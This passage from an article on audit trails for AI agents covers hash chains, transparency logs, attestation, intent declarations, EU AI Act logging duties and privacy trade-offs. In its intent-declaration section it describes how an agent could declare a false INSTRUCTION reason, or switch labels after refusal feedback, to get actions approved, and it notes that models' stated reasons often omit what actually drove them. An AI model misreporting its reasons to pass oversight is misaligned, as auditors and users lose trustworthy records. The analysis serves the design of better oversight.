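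Kühlewind and Birkholz want the audit trail to identify actions that an agent should have referred to a person but didn't. However, an agent that skips an approval has usually classified the action as not needing one, so someone else would have to notice the omission and add the record later.

### Authentic, on time and true

Good labels are of little use if someone can rewrite them. A common protection is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

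```
hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)
```

Here rᵢ is the new record and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If someone changes act-1 from "cancels" to "moves", its hash and every later hash change. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents that works this way, with optional signatures.

A hash chain doesn't stop the log's owner from altering the log. The owner can change act-1 and recompute all the later hashes in a fraction of a second, or delete the last few entries without breaking the chain. An auditor can detect either change only if somebody outside the company kept an earlier hash.

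A *transparency log* is an append-only register, ideally run by an organization other than the company whose records it holds. The company submits a signed record and gets a receipt. From then on, the company can't deny that the record existed or show different versions to different auditors. Kühlewind and Birkholz advise registering records with several logs if one might be compromised.

*Attestation* provides evidence about the software that produced a record. In the weakest form, the agent signs its own statement. In a stronger form, the computer supplies evidence of which software is running, and an outside verifier compares that evidence with trusted reference values. The comparison could show that an approved version of the scheduling agent was running with its approved settings when it canceled the interview.

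According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, attestation establishes whether a record is authentic, and transparency establishes whether it existed as claimed. Whether the record is true is a separate matter. Take an entry that reads "Maya approved canceling the interview":

| Property | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record is authentic | A valid signature and attestation | Maya's app may have logged an approval after she clicked "Allow" on a prompt that didn't mention the interview |
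| The record existed at the time | A receipt from the transparency log | The app may have registered it at 5 p.m. with a timestamp of 9 a.m., and the receipt proves only that it existed by 5 p.m. |
| The record is true | Agreement with the displayed prompt, other systems' records and Maya's own account | Several records may repeat the same mistake |

Late registration isn't always suspicious, since the draft lets a system wait for a network connection. The auditor should compare the time on the receipt with the time in the record and ask about long gaps.

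Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, if all the operators collude, or if the underlying model is badly aligned. But a vague prompt or a badly chosen label can put a false approval in the trail even when none of these problems is present.

### Stating a reason before acting

The records of Maya's request show what the agent did but not why it chose the interview. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, would make the agent explain each action in advance:

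1. The agent submits the action it wants to take, with its goal, its reason, its confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it thinks a person should decide.
2. A separate enforcement component checks that the declaration is complete, signs it and adds it to a log.
3. The component then checks the action against the organization's policy.
4. If the policy allows the action, the component carries it out and logs the result.
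5. The component compares the action that the agent declared with the action that took place, and raises an alert if they don't match.

The agent has to classify its reason for acting, using labels such as RULE_BASED (a fixed procedure), INSTRUCTION (an explicit instruction from a person or a higher-ranking agent) and INFERENCE (a conclusion drawn from context). Few audit formats have a label like INFERENCE, which lets an agent record that nobody told it to take the step.

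Sato also covers systems that infer a task's expected outcome from an ordinary prompt. These systems must mark the result as "derived" and keep the prompt, the name of the model that interpreted it, that model's confidence and any warnings about ambiguity. An auditor could then compare a prompt such as "Find an hour tomorrow" with the goal the system extracted from it.

#### Can an agent still invent a reason?

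Sato claims that fabricating intent after the event is "structurally impossible" in a system that follows the specification. This is fair if it means rewriting the record later, as long as the agent can't reach the signing key or the log. An agent that canceled an interview for a poor reason couldn't replace the recorded reason with a better one after Maya complained.

The design is much less effective against a reason that is false from the start. Suppose the agent asks to run "calendar.cancel", selects INSTRUCTION and writes, "The user asked me to free an hour tomorrow." It then cancels the interview. The final check compares only the names of the declared and completed actions, so it reports a match. The log now contains a signed, dated and unaltered record of an instruction Maya never gave.

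Sato accepts that a declaration isn't proof but argues that an agent leaves a visible inconsistency when it acts against its declared intent. This is useful when an agent declares one action and takes another, but an agent that takes the declared action for a different reason leaves no inconsistency.

Policies that depend on the stated reason give agents an incentive to misstate it. The May 2026 version of the draft includes a sample policy that allows payments only when the reason is INSTRUCTION. In Sato's worked example of the intended process, the policy refuses a payment based on INFERENCE, the agent asks a person to decide, and it pays once that person approves. But the June version requires each refusal to identify the fields that would have led to approval if they had been different. Under the sample policy, the agent could learn that INSTRUCTION would have worked and simply change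 the label.

As a safeguard, an agent that selects INSTRUCTION must identify the credential or session that the instruction came from, so an auditor knows where to look. In Maya's case, the auditor would find a real session and message, but the message doesn't mention the interview. The component also issues a warning when refusals and referrals to a person exceed 40% of an agent's high-confidence requests, measured over at least ten declarations. A false reason that the policy accepts doesn't count toward the total of refusals and referrals.

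#### How reliable are models' explanations?

A model can give a wrong reason without trying to cheat. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that one answer is correct, and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The model's explanation often omits the hint and justifies the answer on other grounds. Models that reason at length before answering tend to mention the hints more often, but they still leave many out.

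Most of these tests use exam-style questions, so they don't provide an error rate for agents that manage calendars or pay invoices. Their results still justify treating a declared reason as a lead rather than as evidence of what caused the action.

If a policy restricts actions based on inference, an agent gains nothing by declaring INFERENCE, so that label is fairly credible. INSTRUCTION may be the label that gets the action approved, so an auditor should check it against the user's messages every time.

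### What the EU AI Act requires

Sato presents these declarations as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but they go beyond what it requires. The article applies only to high-risk AI systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its operation. For most of these systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

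Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to include a reason for each action or proof that a user permitted it. A provider could probably omit Maya's sentence from the log and still comply, as long as people could identify risks and monitor the system without it.

The *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in logging. Other articles require providers and the organizations that use the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Whether an agent is covered depends largely on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that only schedules their interviews probably wouldn't be.

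These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### NIST's questions and the IETF's refusal

Neither NIST nor the IETF has settled how to bind an agent's action to a person's authorization. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked about tamper-proof logs, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind it, and how to tie the agent's identity to that of a person who approves a step. They also asked how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. One proposed area of work is tracking where prompts and other input data came from, which would help with cases like the stranger's note in Maya's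 calendar.

The project would begin with agents inside organizations, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't initially cover the flight booked through three companies' agents.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by its co-author Galluzzo (2026). NCCoE has since opened an online resource hub and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. NIST has also published blog posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The practice guide is still to come.

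The IETF has no working group for these audit records. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form one, with support from Birkholz and a Microsoft employee. The group would have defined common records and a way to pass trace identifiers between services. The IETF declined the request on July 6. Three proposals remain individual drafts: the audit architecture (expires March 11, 2027), Sharif's log format (expires February 19), and Sato's declarations (expire December 30, 2026).

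### What the records reveal about people

An audit trail detailed enough for a reviewer to judge whether the agent had permission contains a lot of private information. Maya's message is harmless, but people also tell agents about illnesses, debts and colleagues they want to dismiss. The agent's stated reasons can repeat these details, and its search results may contain other people's data.

Outside companies can learn about a user's activity from trace identifiers even when the content stays hidden. The calendar service and the mail service both receive "trace-51", so if they compared logs, they could tell that the same request caused the cancellation and the email. By doing this over a year, they could piece together much of what Maya does through her agent. Outside companies can also use the identifiers and parent links to estimate how large a task is and see which agents worked on it.

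Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several remedies, most of which make an auditor's work harder:

| What leaks | Remedy | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The text of prompts and replies | Register only a hash in the transparency log and keep the text elsewhere | Someone must preserve the exact text |
| Private data in the results of an agent's tools | Refer to the results by hash, or encrypt them for a particular auditor | The results or the key must still be available |
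| A user's activity across services | Encrypt the trace identifier for a particular auditor, or use a different identifier with each service | Only someone with the key or the list of matching identifiers can connect the records |
| The agents that handled a task earlier | Replace their names with a meaningless code when the task leaves the company | Only the original company can decode it |

The company that holds the list or decodes the names may be the one under investigation. It could delay or refuse, leaving the auditor unable to connect the six records. Encrypting the identifiers from the start so that an independent auditor can decrypt them would avoid this.

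Hashing also has limits as a privacy measure. The receipt still reveals when an interaction took place. If a message is short and predictable, such as "Cancel my 2 p.m. interview", anyone who sees the hash can hash likely messages until one matches. A company can prevent this guessing by adding a secret random value to the message before hashing it.

Sato is stricter and bans personal information from the agent's stated goals and reasons. The May version of the draft concedes that software can't guarantee compliance, because it may catch an email address but miss a detail that identifies someone indirectly. The ban also makes the reasons less informative. For example, "Canceled an interview to make room for a meeting" is enough only if another record identifies the interview.

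Permanent logs also create a problem when someone asks a company to delete their data. Sato refers to *cryptographic erasure*, in which the company stores the data in encrypted form and destroys the key on request. The log stays intact, but nobody can read the erased part. If Maya had her message erased in January and the candidate complained in February, an auditor could still prove that she had sent something at 9:00, but could no longer check whether it covered the cancellation.
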